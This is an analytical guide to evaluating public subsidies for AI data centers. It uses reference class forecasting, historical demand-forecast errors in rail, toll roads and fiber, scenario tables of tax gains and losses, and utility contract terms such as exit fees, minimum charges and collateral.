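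Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that forecasting errors probably lead governments to build things they should never have started. Their data can't establish this alone, because a project can miss its forecasts and still be worth having. If planners expected $2 of benefits for every $1 of cost, the average cost overrun of 39 percent and benefit shortfall of 6 percent would still leave about $1.35 of benefits per $1 spent. With the average errors for rail, a railway with the same expected return would produce only about 94 cents and lose money. The database records how far each forecast missed, but not what the benefits were worth. First-year use also leaves out running costs and any later growth, though Flyvbjerg and Bester say that projects with a weak first year rarely catch up. Evaluating a data center subsidy therefore still requires a break-even calculation that uses the corrected cost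 and opening date.

### How late data centers run

The best-known figure on data center delays comes from Atif Ansar, who teaches at Oxford and has written papers with Flyvbjerg. He told Fierce Network, for its article *Optimism could kill the data center boom*, that nine in ten data centers run late and that the average delay is 34 percent. That would add about eight months to a two-year schedule.

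Ansar has a commercial interest in the subject because he co-founded Foresight, which sells project management software and gets around 40 percent of its business from data centers. The company used privileged information from the private equity firms financing the projects, so outsiders can't check the sample or see which promised dates he started from. But he has presumably seen real schedules, which outside trackers have to infer from announcements and photographs.

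Currence, an energy data company, tracks 777 announced projects larger than 50 megawatts. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported in July that developers had scheduled about 16 gigawatts to open this year but only about 5 gigawatts was under construction. Currence expected 30 to 50 percent of the year's capacity to be late. That seems low, because 11 of the 16 gigawatts in its own count, or 69 percent, showed no visible progress, and a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Some of those sites may have been further along than they looked, however. Epoch AI, a research group that times the construction of very large campuses, warns that high-resolution satellite images are sporadic and construction start dates are imprecise.

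Currence also found that more than a quarter of the capacity due in 2025 missed its date, and that developers quietly postponed another 10 percent of projects.

SynMax, a satellite analytics company, estimated in April that almost 40 percent of American projects were at risk of falling behind, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. Its data suggested that major projects involving Microsoft, OpenAI and others would be more than three months late, though the companies deny this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. SynMax also has a commercial interest, since it promotes its data to investors in *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026). A white paper from the Oxford Smith School and Marex, a financial services firm, puts the share behind schedule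 at 35 to 50 percent. Ansar was its lead author, so it does not independently confirm his earlier figure.

As these estimates spread, some people restated them as claims that half of the data centers due in 2026 had been canceled. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a rival tracker, rejected both the estimates and the cancellation claims. Over six months, its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent for sites that hyperscale companies build themselves and by less than 5 percent for colocation. But a steady forecast doesn't show that projects met their developers' dates, because SemiAnalysis may already have allowed for delays when it made the forecast.

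Texas has a public record of what actually arrives. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, compares large customers' requests for power with their later use. ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) covers requests backed by a company officer's letter instead of a signed contract. Of the demand due in 2024, 55.4 percent was in service by February 2025. Data centers due from 2022 to 2024 drew 49.8 percent of the power they had requested. ERCOT multiplies the two percentages, so it counts a 100-megawatt data center request as 27.6 megawatts. (If the second percentage already includes data centers that had not opened, this discounts them twice.)

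These figures don't separate late projects from projects that will never open, or from open data centers that use less power than they requested. An evaluator needs to estimate delay and cancellation separately, because a canceled data center never pays the taxes that a late one eventually pays. Records of finished projects can't be used to estimate cancellation rates because they exclude canceled projects.

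### Reference class forecasting for a data center

ERCOT's adjustment is a simple form of reference class forecasting. In May 2026, ERCOT proposed a similar correction to its long-term forecast, based on the rate at which past computing customers had actually connected (ERCOT, 2026).

The full method has four steps:

1. Choose a class of finished projects that resemble the new one.
2. Calculate each project's overrun and sort the results from smallest to largest.
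3. Decide how much risk of exceeding the new estimate is acceptable.
4. Find the overrun that only that share of past projects exceeded, and add it to the estimate.

The amount added to an estimate is called an uplift. Britain's Department for Transport was an early user of uplifts, and *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) gives its figures. Planners who accepted a 50 percent risk of overrun had to add 15 percent to the estimated cost of a road and 40 percent to that of a railway. To cut the risk to 10 percent, they had to add 45 percent for a road and 68 percent for a railway.

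Flyvbjerg credits repetition, or modularity, with keeping solar power close to budget. Data centers are also modular, so an ordinary one should have smaller cost overruns than a one-off building. But if Ansar is even roughly right, data centers still tend to open late despite this repetition. The best past projects to use for adjusting the opening date are other data centers, preferably by the same developer and in the same power market.

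A campus with its own power plant needs more than one reference class. The evaluator can compare the buildings with other data centers, a gas plant with thermal power plants and a reactor with nuclear plants. Patrizio reported that projects generating all or part of their own power make up fewer than 10 percent of announced sites but nearly half of announced capacity. Most subsidy applications will therefore involve sites without their own generation, but many of the largest will include it.

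The amount of time to add to a promised schedule depends heavily on the accepted risk of overrun. Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage*, pooled 200 nuclear projects, most of them power plants. The schedule uplift was 40 percent for a 50 percent risk of overrun and 104 percent for a 20 percent risk. A reactor promised in eight years would therefore have about even odds of being ready within 11 years and a one-in-five chance of taking more than 16.

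The campus also can't open until every part is finished. If the buildings and the power plant each have an 80 percent chance of meeting the date, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that both will meet it is 64 percent. A company can reduce this risk by arranging temporary power from the grid, but the evaluator should ask to see the contract.

Companies will often argue that their project is better than the past projects used for comparison. Budzier and colleagues advise accepting such arguments only on hard evidence, since they can bring back the optimism that the uplift is meant to correct. A firm delivery date for turbines might justify a smaller uplift, but general confidence in the management team would not.

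Suppose a company promises to open a data center 24 months after the county signs. Ansar has given only a summary of his data, so this example uses 20 invented projects that match it, with 18 late and an average delay of 34 percent. Ten finish no more than 25 percent late, 16 no more than 55 percent late, and 18 no more than 75 percent late. The slowest takes twice as long as planned.

| Acceptable risk of missing the date | Uplift | Adjusted opening |
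|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 25 percent | 30 months |
| 20 percent | 55 percent | 37 months |
| 10 percent | 75 percent | 42 months |

Adding the average delay of 34 percent would give 32 months, but eight of the 20 projects had delays longer than the average. The right row depends on how the county will use the estimate. If it only wants a realistic forecast, 30 months is reasonable. If it plans to hire teachers or repay a loan with the new tax revenue, it should budget for 37 or 42 months. The county can still hold the company to 24 months, because a later deadline would let the company take longer.

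The same steps work for cost. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a variant that starts with the planner's own estimate and moves it toward the average for similar past projects. The adjustment is larger when such estimates have proved less reliable.

Some evidence suggests that the method helps. Eliasson cites a 2021 study by Park, which found that overruns fell after Britain adopted it. But he warns that adding the same percentage to every project of one type leaves their ranking unchanged, so it doesn't help a government choose between them. The method also makes the estimate more accurate without making the project cheaper, as *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) points out.

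### How a private overrun reaches public budgets

An overrun on a private data center reaches the public only indirectly, and the effects vary a good deal in size.

Delay alone may cost governments less than it seems to. In the hypothetical $2 billion project, governments expect to collect taxes with a present value of $300 million. If every payment arrives eight months late, that value falls by about $8 million at a 4 percent discount rate. But the value of the $307 million in waived taxes falls by about the same amount, because those taxes are also delayed by eight months. Delay does harm mostly when a county has already committed the revenue, as may have happened in Loudoun County's pandemic shortfall.

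The effect of a delay also depends on when each tax break starts. A company that opens late loses part of a ten-year abatement that begins at signing, but gets all ten years if the abatement begins at opening.

When exempt equipment costs more than expected, the state waives more sales tax. If the project's first $1.4 billion of exempt equipment ends up costing 20 percent more, state and local governments waive about $20 million of additional sales tax. At a but-for share of 30 percent, they would have collected about $14 million of that without the subsidy. More expensive equipment also raises the property tax bill, so the county may gain from an overrun while the state loses. An overrun on the building increases the waived sales tax only if the state also exempts building materials, as some do.

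Public works built for a data center can sit idle if it opens late or is canceled. The county in the example spends $15 million on a road and water main before the data center opens. At 4 percent interest, each year of delay costs $600,000, and if the company cancels, the county has spent $15 million on works that few people may need. Grid equipment can cost far more, and electricity customers may have to pay for it, as they sometimes do for unfinished nuclear plants.

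The evaluator can add the risk of cancellation to the earlier formula. Let q be the chance that the company cancels after the government has spent K. Then:

Gain = (1 − q)[bR − (1 − b)C] − K

With the road, water main and land discount, K is $20 million. At a but-for share of 90 percent, a 15 percent chance of cancellation lowers the expected gain from about $219 million to $183 million. The drop would be slightly smaller if the county could recover the land. The break-even share barely changes, because canceled projects don't use their tax breaks either.

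A company in trouble may also ask for more help. Ansar told Fierce Network that a three-month delay can basically wipe out a data center's net present value, and that tenants may walk away. By then the county may have built the road and announced the jobs, making the request hard to refuse. Eliasson describes a similar weakness in Sweden, where landowners and municipalities can demand expensive extras because they know the government is unlikely to cancel a project. He recommends keeping decisions reversible until costs and benefits are reasonably clear, and telling everyone that early approval is not a promise to build. A county could approve a data center subsidy in principle but wait to commit until the company has a final design and a power contract. It could also put off building the road until work starts on the site.

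In the worst case, the company that was supposed to pay no longer exists. Swiss nuclear operators pay into state-controlled funds for waste storage, but nobody will know the true cost until decades after the last plant closes. Budzier and colleagues, working for a foundation that wanted operators to set aside more, note that the owners will probably no longer exist in their present form by then and that Swiss law passes the remaining risk to the public. A data center leaves a much smaller bill, but a developer may set up a separate company for each site, so a county should check whether the company signing the agreement has any assets besides the project.

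## Testing whether the demand will last

A data center that opens on time still needs someone to pay for its computing for as long as the public commitment runs. Developers often answer this concern with a forecast of how fast AI will grow, but a deal depends on three separate forecasts:

- People and businesses will keep wanting more AI.
- They will want computing from this site, with its particular location, power supply and equipment.
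- The company that owns or rents the site will be able to pay for it.

The first can come true while the other two fail. In 2023, when AI computing was scarce, Microsoft rented servers from its competitor Oracle for its Bing search engine. AI use grew enormously over the next three years. Microsoft nevertheless declined to renew the contract and has been switching the servers off, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026). It did so because the servers contain older Nvidia processors that no longer meet its needs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *逐步终止！美国科技巨头，大动作* (2026).

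Microsoft also dropped a letter of intent for 1.35 gigawatts in West Virginia and canceled an agreement worth about $3 billion with the computing supplier Nscale in Loughton, England. It left the Loughton project because the site was not expected to have electricity until the 2030s (Patrizio, 2026, *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*). Microsoft still wanted computing capacity, having committed more than $80 billion to renting it from outside suppliers.

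Some sites fail before anyone builds on them. Uko (2026), in *Blackstone-owned QTS abandons planned world's largest data center campus*, reports that the developer QTS gave up a 2,100-acre campus in Virginia after years of lawsuits and a dispute over newspaper notices. Christian (2026), in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry*, describes a huge number of projects falling through. An evaluator can't tell from a count of cancellations which forecast failed, and so needs the reason for each one.

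OpenAI illustrates the third forecast. In 2025, it agreed to pay Oracle an average of about $60 billion a year for computing, when its own revenue for the year was on track to reach $13 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure*. By the end of November 2026, its annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue times twelve) was about $50 billion, Fortune reported in December, citing The Wall Street Journal. Revenue had grown quickly but was still less than the average yearly payment in that one contract, so OpenAI would need much more revenue or outside money to pay it.

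### How traffic forecasts compared with actual use

Transport has some of the best data comparing demand forecasts with actual use. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2013) compared first-year traffic on 210 projects in 14 countries with the forecast available when the government decided to build. Robert Bain and colleagues at the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's did the same for 104 toll roads, bridges and tunnels (summarized in Harvey, 2019, *Traffic forecasting performance of PPP and toll roads*).

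| Project type | Projects | Average first-year traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 25 | 51 percent below forecast |
| Toll roads, bridges and tunnels | 104 | 23 percent below forecast |
| Roads, mostly highways | 183 | 9.5 percent above forecast |

The rail figure leaves out two German projects with unusually high traffic. Including them reduces the average shortfall to 40 percent, close to the 34 percent in Flyvbjerg and Bester's larger sample.

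Half of road forecasts were also off by more than 20 percent, but road forecasts were too low about as often as they were too high, as we would expect if the errors came from uncertainty alone. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that uncertainty can't explain why rail forecasts were so consistently too high.

Toll road forecasts also tend to be too high. Bain (2009), in *Error and optimism bias in toll road traffic forecasts*, compared the toll roads he studied with the roads Flyvbjerg studied. According to the World Bank (2022), he found a similar spread of errors in both groups and attributed the toll roads' lower average traffic relative to forecast to optimism bias. The published standard deviations are less similar than this suggests, at 26 percentage points for toll roads and 44 for the others, but the difference in averages is large.

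Toll roads may fall short of their traffic forecasts partly because drivers have to pay. When Sydney's Cross City Tunnel opened in 2005, it carried about a third of the forecast traffic. The operator then removed the toll for five weeks and traffic jumped, according to Frontier Economics (2014). Many people wanted to use the tunnel, but not at that price. AI has a similar gap between use and paid demand, since more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's users in 2025 were estimated to be on the free version. An evaluator should therefore ask how much computing customers will buy at a price that covers the site's costs.

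On the toll roads Bain studied, average traffic rose only from 77 percent of the forecast in the first year to 80 percent in the fifth, although promoters often say that a slow start will correct itself. A toll road still has decades to recover after that, but a data center's first servers last only about five years.

When a demand forecast is too high, planners also build too much. Bangkok's Skytrain planners expected 2.5 times as many passengers as it attracted. The operator had to run shorter trains than the platforms were built for and leave many cars in the depot. A data center's grid connection can be too large for the same reason.

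### Why forecasts made to win a bid run high

When a government auctions the right to build and run a toll road, the company that expects the most traffic can afford to make the best offer. The winning forecast therefore tends to be too high, even if every bidder is honest. This is the same winner's curse described earlier for costs.

Advisers may also gain from a high forecast. On one toll road, the engineering firm Wilbur Smith was offered $12 million in contracts if the project's bonds sold, according to Streetsblog's *The Great Traffic Projection Swindle* (2014). The road carried a third to a half of the traffic Wilbur Smith had predicted and went bankrupt in 2010. Streetsblog's *4 ways road builders game the numbers to justify highways* (2016) reports that Bain has listed 21 ways to inflate a toll road forecast.

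Forecasters rarely face consequences for being wrong. Investors in Brisbane's CLEM7 tunnel sued the forecasting firm AECOM after traffic came in as much as 70 percent below expectations, but Streetsblog describes the threat of a lawsuit as almost the only deterrent.

A data center developer has similar reasons to be optimistic. A high forecast helps it win a subsidy, borrow money and reserve power, sometimes from several utilities at once for a single project. Ahamed (2026) argues in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* that technology companies may know they are collectively overinvesting, but each has a strong incentive to continue because the rewards for winning look enormous.

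Bain recommended independent peer review. For a data center, the reviewer's fee should not depend on whether the deal closes, and the evaluator should check whether the original forecaster's fee did.

### Railways and fiber lost money while demand grew

Railway investors in the 1840s were right that Britain would use far more rail transport. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, blames most of their losses on bad forecasts rather than fraud. According to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko 2012), promoters promised that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. The lines cost 50 to 100 percent more and seem to have brought in £1,000 to £1,500. At the midpoints of those ranges, yearly revenue before running costs was less than 4 percent of the construction cost, instead of the promised 10 percent.

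Total demand kept rising. Between 1845 and 1850, the network grew from 2,536 miles to 6,621, while yearly revenue per mile fell from £3,470 to £2,080. Multiplying these figures gives total revenue of roughly £8.8 million in 1845 and £13.8 million in 1850. Customers were spending over 50 percent more on railways, but the network had grown by 160 percent.

The losses fell on private shareholders, who financed nearly all of the construction. An index of railway shares fell 64 percent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Odlyzko (2010) writes in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that the companies kept building because they had already spent so much that a small return was better than none. So passengers and freight customers got their railways. Share prices partly recovered, but in 1855 *The Economist* still considered the railways great commercial failures.

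Investment booms don't always end this way. Britain's earlier railway mania, in the 1830s, was also wildly speculative but made money for investors, according to *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010). Its success helped persuade people to invest in the 1840s.

American railroads recovered faster. Ahamed writes that the network doubled between 1865 and 1872, mostly with borrowed money. Within two years of the 1873 crash, railroads had stopped paying interest on a third of their bonds. The crash set construction back by about five years, and the railroads then supported economic growth for half a century.

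The fiber boom of the late 1990s had a different cause. From the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, American companies increased their long-distance fiber about fivefold, and better equipment let each fiber carry about 100 times as much data. Capacity therefore grew about 500-fold while demand grew about fourfold, according to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*.

Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but executives widely repeated the claim that it was doubling every three months, or growing 16-fold a year. They also applied the internet's growth rate to the entire network, although the internet used only about 10 percent of long-distance bandwidth in 1997.

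The price of capacity between major American and European cities then fell about 70 percent in each of three successive years, according to Mark (2002), in *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?*, which compounds to a fall of about 97 percent. The price of one type of ten-year phone line contract dropped from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million in 2001, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*.

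Some analysts denied that there was a fiber glut. Deseret News' *Is glut killing fiber-optic firms?* reports Merrill Lynch's estimate that less than 9 percent of the world's fiber was in use, along with critics' objection that this counted spare fiber companies had laid to avoid digging up the street again. eWeek's *Study* reports that a consultant's study, conducted with the carriers' cooperation, found 63 percent of major American routes "at or near capacity," which appears to mean the 14 of 22 routes running at 70 percent of capacity. Both sides could be right, because Merrill Lynch counted all the fiber in the ground while the consultant counted only fiber with equipment attached. An evaluator should ask whether a data center occupancy figure includes empty buildings and unused power.

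The carriers' shareholders and lenders took the losses. WorldCom and others went bankrupt, and the stock of the fiber company Level 3 fell 95 percent. Much of the fiber sat unused for more than a decade, until video streaming and other services absorbed it in the early 2010s, and a delay that long would be too long for a data center with a 20-year tax break.

### Evidence for and against lasting AI demand

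Recent forecasts about AI have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of the year, but it reached 94 percent by September.

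Todd says that in early 2025 he gave too much weight to the possibility that progress would slow to its earlier trend. Danish road planners made a similar mistake when they lowered their forecasts after the oil crises of the 1970s, and traffic then boomed. Today's forecasters could make the opposite mistake by assuming that the current pace will continue.

Not every forecast was too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median predictions of test scores for 2025 were mostly about right. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

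Rental prices are more direct evidence of demand for computing, and they suggest that computing is still scarce, unlike fiber during the glut. Nvidia introduced its H100 processor in 2022, yet customers were still paying $2.74 an hour for one in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An H100 rented around the clock at that price would bring in about $24,000 a year. In late November, the newer B200 rented for about $9.52 an hour and the B300 for $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The H100's price rose that week, as did the B200's, while the B300's fell.

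But these prices can change quickly, and they don't show how many processors are idle. An evaluator should ask the operator what share of its installed computing capacity has paying customers.

Recent revenue news is less encouraging. The same Fortune report says OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly flat from late September to late November, though the company says it is growing rapidly. Two months is too short a period to establish a trend. Todd puts Anthropic's revenue at about $65 billion in September, so the two companies were probably earning at least $115 billion a year combined, well above what the superforecasters expected. If customers are moving from one company to the other, a data center leased to the company they are leaving could be in trouble even while overall demand for AI is healthy.

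Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, expects the whole buildout to fail. He makes four arguments:

- AI revenue will not grow enough to repay a planned $5 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030.
- Companies will borrow heavily to buy processors that may be obsolete in two or three years.
- Shortages of labor, materials and grid connections will prevent companies from building fast enough.
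- Larger models are bringing diminishing returns, and their output will remain untrustworthy.

The claim of diminishing returns looks weak after the progress of 2026. The shortages are real, but they could help a data center that already has power by limiting its competition.

His arguments about revenue and debt are harder to dismiss. The consultancy Bain & Company estimated in 2025 that the industry would need $2 trillion in yearly AI revenue by 2030. To get there from $115 billion, revenue would have to roughly double every year for four years. The real requirement is lower because other companies earn AI revenue too. OpenAI has also recently grown faster than that. But a county's school budget shouldn't depend on revenue doubling for four more years.

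The evidence therefore suggests that AI demand will be strong over the next few years, but it provides little basis for predicting demand over the following 15. It also can't show whether a particular site will keep its customer.

### What remains if demand disappoints

In earlier booms, society often benefited from the infrastructure that failed investors left behind. Kshirsagar notes in the Princeton analysis *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that railroad track laid in the 1880s was still economically useful in the 1920s. Power plants from the 1920s and 1930s lasted 40 to 50 years, and much of the fiber from the 1990s is still in use. He estimates that AI processors are useful for only one to three years, so a bankrupt data center may have little computing equipment worth buying.

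Kshirsagar also argues that the benefits of AI may spread less widely than those of railroads and electricity. Railroads and power companies charged for transport or electricity and couldn't take much of their customers' profits, partly because regulators limited their rates. The largest cloud companies face no comparable limit on AI prices, and they can see which applications succeed and launch competing products. He considers freely available AI models the main reason the benefits might still spread widely.

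The rental market suggests that one to three years is too short an estimate of the chips' useful life, at least for now. In late 2026, customers were still renting Nvidia's H100, which had been on sale for about four years. But Microsoft's decision to leave Oracle's servers shows that a leading company may reject processors that others would still use. In a glut, newer chips would also be cheap, so old ones would probably go out of use sooner and lose most of their value, just when their owners most needed to sell them.

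The site itself should keep more of its value. In the hypothetical $2 billion data center, half the money pays for land, buildings, and power and cooling equipment that lasts all 20 years. A new operator could reuse much of this, although newer processors may need different cooling. The operator would still have to spend about $1 billion on computing equipment before reopening, whereas the buyer of a bankrupt railway could run trains on the existing track.

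The grid connection may be the most valuable thing left. Where a new connection takes years, as in Loughton, another company might want a site that already has power. A competitor that took the first tenant's customers, for example, may want the site. But if demand for AI has fallen everywhere, there will be many empty data centers and few companies looking for one, so an evaluator should not assume that a replacement tenant will arrive.

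### A demand test for one deal

The evaluator should start by asking for the name of the company that will use the computing and a copy of its contract. A signed lease is much better evidence of demand than a letter of intent, such as the one Microsoft was able to drop in West Virginia. The contract should also state when the company can leave, for example if power arrives late.

The next test is whether the lease lasts as long as the subsidy. Microsoft's rental from Oracle lasted about three years. If a data center has a 20-year exemption but a five-year lease, the government is relying on a renewal or a new tenant for the other 15 years. The company may have good reason to expect a renewal, but it should explain why.

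The evaluator should then check whether the tenant can pay by comparing its yearly commitments at all its sites with its revenue and cash, because a company may be able to afford one lease but not all of them. If the tenant is a subsidiary, the evaluator should find out whether its parent guarantees the rent. A hyperscale company using its own site may be financially strong, but it can still move the work elsewhere.

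The last step is to calculate what happens to public finances if the site is only partly used or closes early. The table shows the results for the $2 billion example, using the earlier formula and a 4 percent discount rate. Amounts are present values in millions of dollars. The gains and losses include the $20 million for public works and the land discount.

| Scenario | Probability | Taxes paid | Taxes waived | Result if but-for share is 30% | 60% | 90% |
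|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full use for 20 years | 50% | 300 | 307 | −145 | +37 | +219 |
| Half use for 20 years | 30% | 150 | 153 | −82 | +9 | +100 |
| Exit at the end of year seven | 20% | 132 | 204 | −123 | −22 | +79 |
| Weighted average | | 221 | 240 | −122 | +17 | +155 |

In the half-use scenario, every tax paid or waived falls by half. In the exit scenario, the company replaces its servers in year five as planned, then leaves in year seven and takes the new servers with it. The empty site then generates no tax and attracts no new tenant.

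An early exit weakens the case for the subsidy the most. The break-even but-for share is 54 percent with full use, 57 percent with half use and 67 percent with an exit in year seven. By then, the state and local governments have waived sales tax on two sets of servers but collected only seven years of other taxes.

At a but-for share of 30 percent, however, the governments lose less if the project disappoints, because most of the tax breaks go to investment that would have come anyway and a smaller project receives fewer of them. Weak demand is therefore mainly a risk for deals that would otherwise have been worthwhile.

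The probabilities are illustrative judgments, since no long public record shows how often AI data centers lose their tenants. But past data suggests that half use is a realistic possibility. As noted earlier, data centers in Texas drew only about half the power they had requested. If the errors in Bain's toll road data followed a bell curve, about 15 percent of the roads would have carried less than half their forecast traffic.

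An evaluator should publish the probabilities used and show how the result changes with different ones. For a site with no named user, it might be more reasonable to assume a 25 percent chance of full use, 35 percent of half use and 40 percent of an early exit. Those probabilities would cut the expected gain from $17 million to about $4 million at a but-for share of 60 percent.

The table also leaves out grid equipment. If the company left at the end of year seven, $65 million of the $100 million substation and lines in the earlier example would still be unpaid. At the table's 20 percent chance of that departure, the expected cost is about $10 million in present value. If other customers have to pay the unpaid balance, the expected gain of $17 million at a but-for share of 60 percent could fall to about $7 million. For the site with no named user, the expected cost is about $20 million, which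 would turn the $4 million gain into a loss.

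## Deciding whether the electricity deal protects other customers

A data center with a modest tax break can still be a bad deal for the public if other electricity customers end up paying for the power plants and lines that serve it. The utility Entergy plans to spend $12.9 billion on seven gas plants for one Meta campus in Louisiana, according to S&P Global.

### How a utility recovers the cost of plants and lines

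A regulated utility raises money from lenders and shareholders to build a plant or a line, then recovers it from customers over several decades. Each year it charges customers for depreciation, which repays part of the original cost, and for a return on whatever they have not yet repaid. With equal yearly depreciation:

Balance after n years = C(1 − n/N)

Charge for a year = C/N + r × (balance at the start of the year)

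Here C is the construction cost, N is the recovery period in years and r is the rate of return, which covers interest, shareholders' profit and income tax. A federal loan can lower r. Fuel and running costs are extra.

The state regulator adds up these costs, divides them among classes of customers, such as households and large industry, and sets rates to match. The regulator can refuse to let the utility recover money spent imprudently. But if the utility acted sensibly on a forecast that turned out wrong, customers normally pay for the mistake. The utility earns a return on what it builds, so it has some reason to accept a high forecast.

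In some states, including Ohio, the local utility owns only the wires. Independent companies own the power plants and take the loss if a plant's customers disappear.

### How a data center's costs reach other customers

A discounted rate is the most obvious way a deal can raise other customers' bills, but it does so only if the data center pays less than the extra cost of serving it. If that cost is 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and everyone else pays 10, a rate of 7 cents still contributes a cent toward shared costs, while a rate of 5 cents leaves other customers to cover the missing cent.

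A discount can also appear later, when market prices change. Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, lets some large customers pay wholesale market prices for generation. Dominion and staff at the state's regulator, the Virginia State Corporation Commission, agreed that this can shift costs to other customers if market prices fall below the standard rate and the large customers use more power than Dominion buys in the market. In its *Final Order* (2025), the commission told Dominion to keep enrollment below the amount of power it buys in the market, but set no explicit cap.

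Shared grid costs are harder to see. Regulators usually divide the cost of transmission lines by a formula, such as each customer class's share of peak demand. Suppose a data center needs a $200 million line but accounts for 20 percent of the peak. Under the formula, it pays $40 million and everyone else pays $160 million. The alternative is to bill the company directly for equipment that only it needs. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, argues that making data centers pay for the lines to their own campuses would have given other customers the most immediate relief, and that the commission failed to address this option.

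A data center can also leave stranded costs, because a power plant may take 30 years to pay off while the contract that justified building it lasts 15.

A large new data center can raise market prices even if it pays its own utility in full under its contract. Power plants take years to build, so when demand grows quickly, more expensive plants have to run and every buyer in the market pays more.

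### A 30-year plant for a 15-year customer

Suppose a utility builds a 400-megawatt gas plant for $1 billion, about the same cost per megawatt as Entergy's seven plants. It expects to recover the money over 30 years with a return of 8 percent. A data center signs a 15-year contract for the plant's full capacity and agrees to pay the yearly charge, which starts at $113 million.

If the company pays every bill for 15 years and then leaves, $500 million of the cost still has to be recovered. The company owes no exit fee because it has kept its contract. If the utility had collected equal yearly payments, as on a mortgage, $760 million would remain, because the early payments would have gone mostly to the utility's return on its investment.

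The simplest remedy is to recover the whole cost within the contract. That would raise the first year's charge from $113 million to $147 million and leave nothing unpaid after year 15. If the company refuses the higher charge, other customers are bearing a risk that the company considers too expensive to bear itself.

Three common contract terms deal with earlier trouble.

A minimum-demand charge makes the company pay for a set share of its contracted capacity even if it uses less. Suppose the data center uses only half its capacity in the first year. With no minimum, other customers would have to cover $57 million of the plant's cost. A 60 percent minimum would cut that to $45 million, and an 85 percent minimum to $17 million.

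An exit fee applies when the company leaves before the contract ends. If it leaves after six years, the unrecovered balance is $800 million. The full charges for the other nine years of the contract would be worth about $550 million at that date, using an 8 percent discount rate. A fee equal to the remaining minimum charges would therefore be worth $330 million with a 60 percent minimum or $467 million with an 85 percent minimum. (A contract that added up the payments without discounting them would collect more.)

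Collateral is cash or a bank's promise that the utility can draw on if the company fails to pay. It makes the utility more likely to get the money it is owed, but doesn't increase the amount. Dominion's new terms require $1.5 million per megawatt, which would be $600 million here, and release one-fourteenth of that amount each year. After six years, $343 million would be left. A company with strong credit can reduce its collateral by up to 70 percent, which would leave as little as $103 million.

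| What happens after year six | Utility collects | Balance left for other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaves, no exit fee | $0 | $800 million |
| Company pays a fee based on a 60 percent minimum | $330 million | $470 million |
| Company pays a fee based on an 85 percent minimum | $467 million | $333 million |
| Company goes bankrupt owing the $467 million fee, full collateral | $343 million | $457 million |
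| Same bankruptcy, collateral reduced for good credit | $103 million | $697 million |

The bankruptcy rows assume that the utility recovers nothing beyond the collateral and has no other unpaid charges to cover with it.

The plant would still be worth something. If the utility could earn $50 million a year from it above running costs for the remaining 24 years, that income would be worth about $526 million. That amount plus the fee based on a 60 percent minimum would slightly exceed the balance. But if AI demand collapsed generally, power would probably be cheap just when the utility had to sell it.

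As in the demand test, an evaluator should weight the balance left for other customers by the chance that the company leaves early. The evaluator should list the balance at the end of the contract separately, along with the chance that the company won't renew.

### What three real arrangements require

The next table compares a tariff in Ohio, a new customer class in Virginia and Entergy Louisiana's first contract with Meta.

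| | AEP Ohio | Dominion | Entergy and Meta, first three plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts to apply | July 2025 | January 2027 | Regulators approved the plants in August 2025 |
| Contract length | Up to 12 years | 14 years | 15 years |
| Minimum payment | Up to 85 percent of contracted capacity | 85 percent for lines, 60 percent for generation | A monthly minimum, amount confidential |
| Security | Half of all minimum charges, waived for companies with strong credit and ample cash | $1.5 million per megawatt, less up to 70 percent for good credit | Parent company guarantee and credit insurance |
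| Early exit | Three years of minimum charges, and only late in the contract | All remaining minimum charges | A termination fee, amount confidential |
| Main risk left with others | Lines that outlast the contract, regional power prices | The same, plus generation above the minimum | Plants that outlast the contract, any shortfall in Meta's payments |

AEP Ohio's terms cover new data centers of 25 megawatts or more. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others had proposed different terms, but the state's regulator chose a settlement that the utility had reached with the regulator's staff and consumer groups (PUCO, 2025). *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), by the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's advocate for households, argues that the technology companies' version would have shifted more costs onto residential bills.

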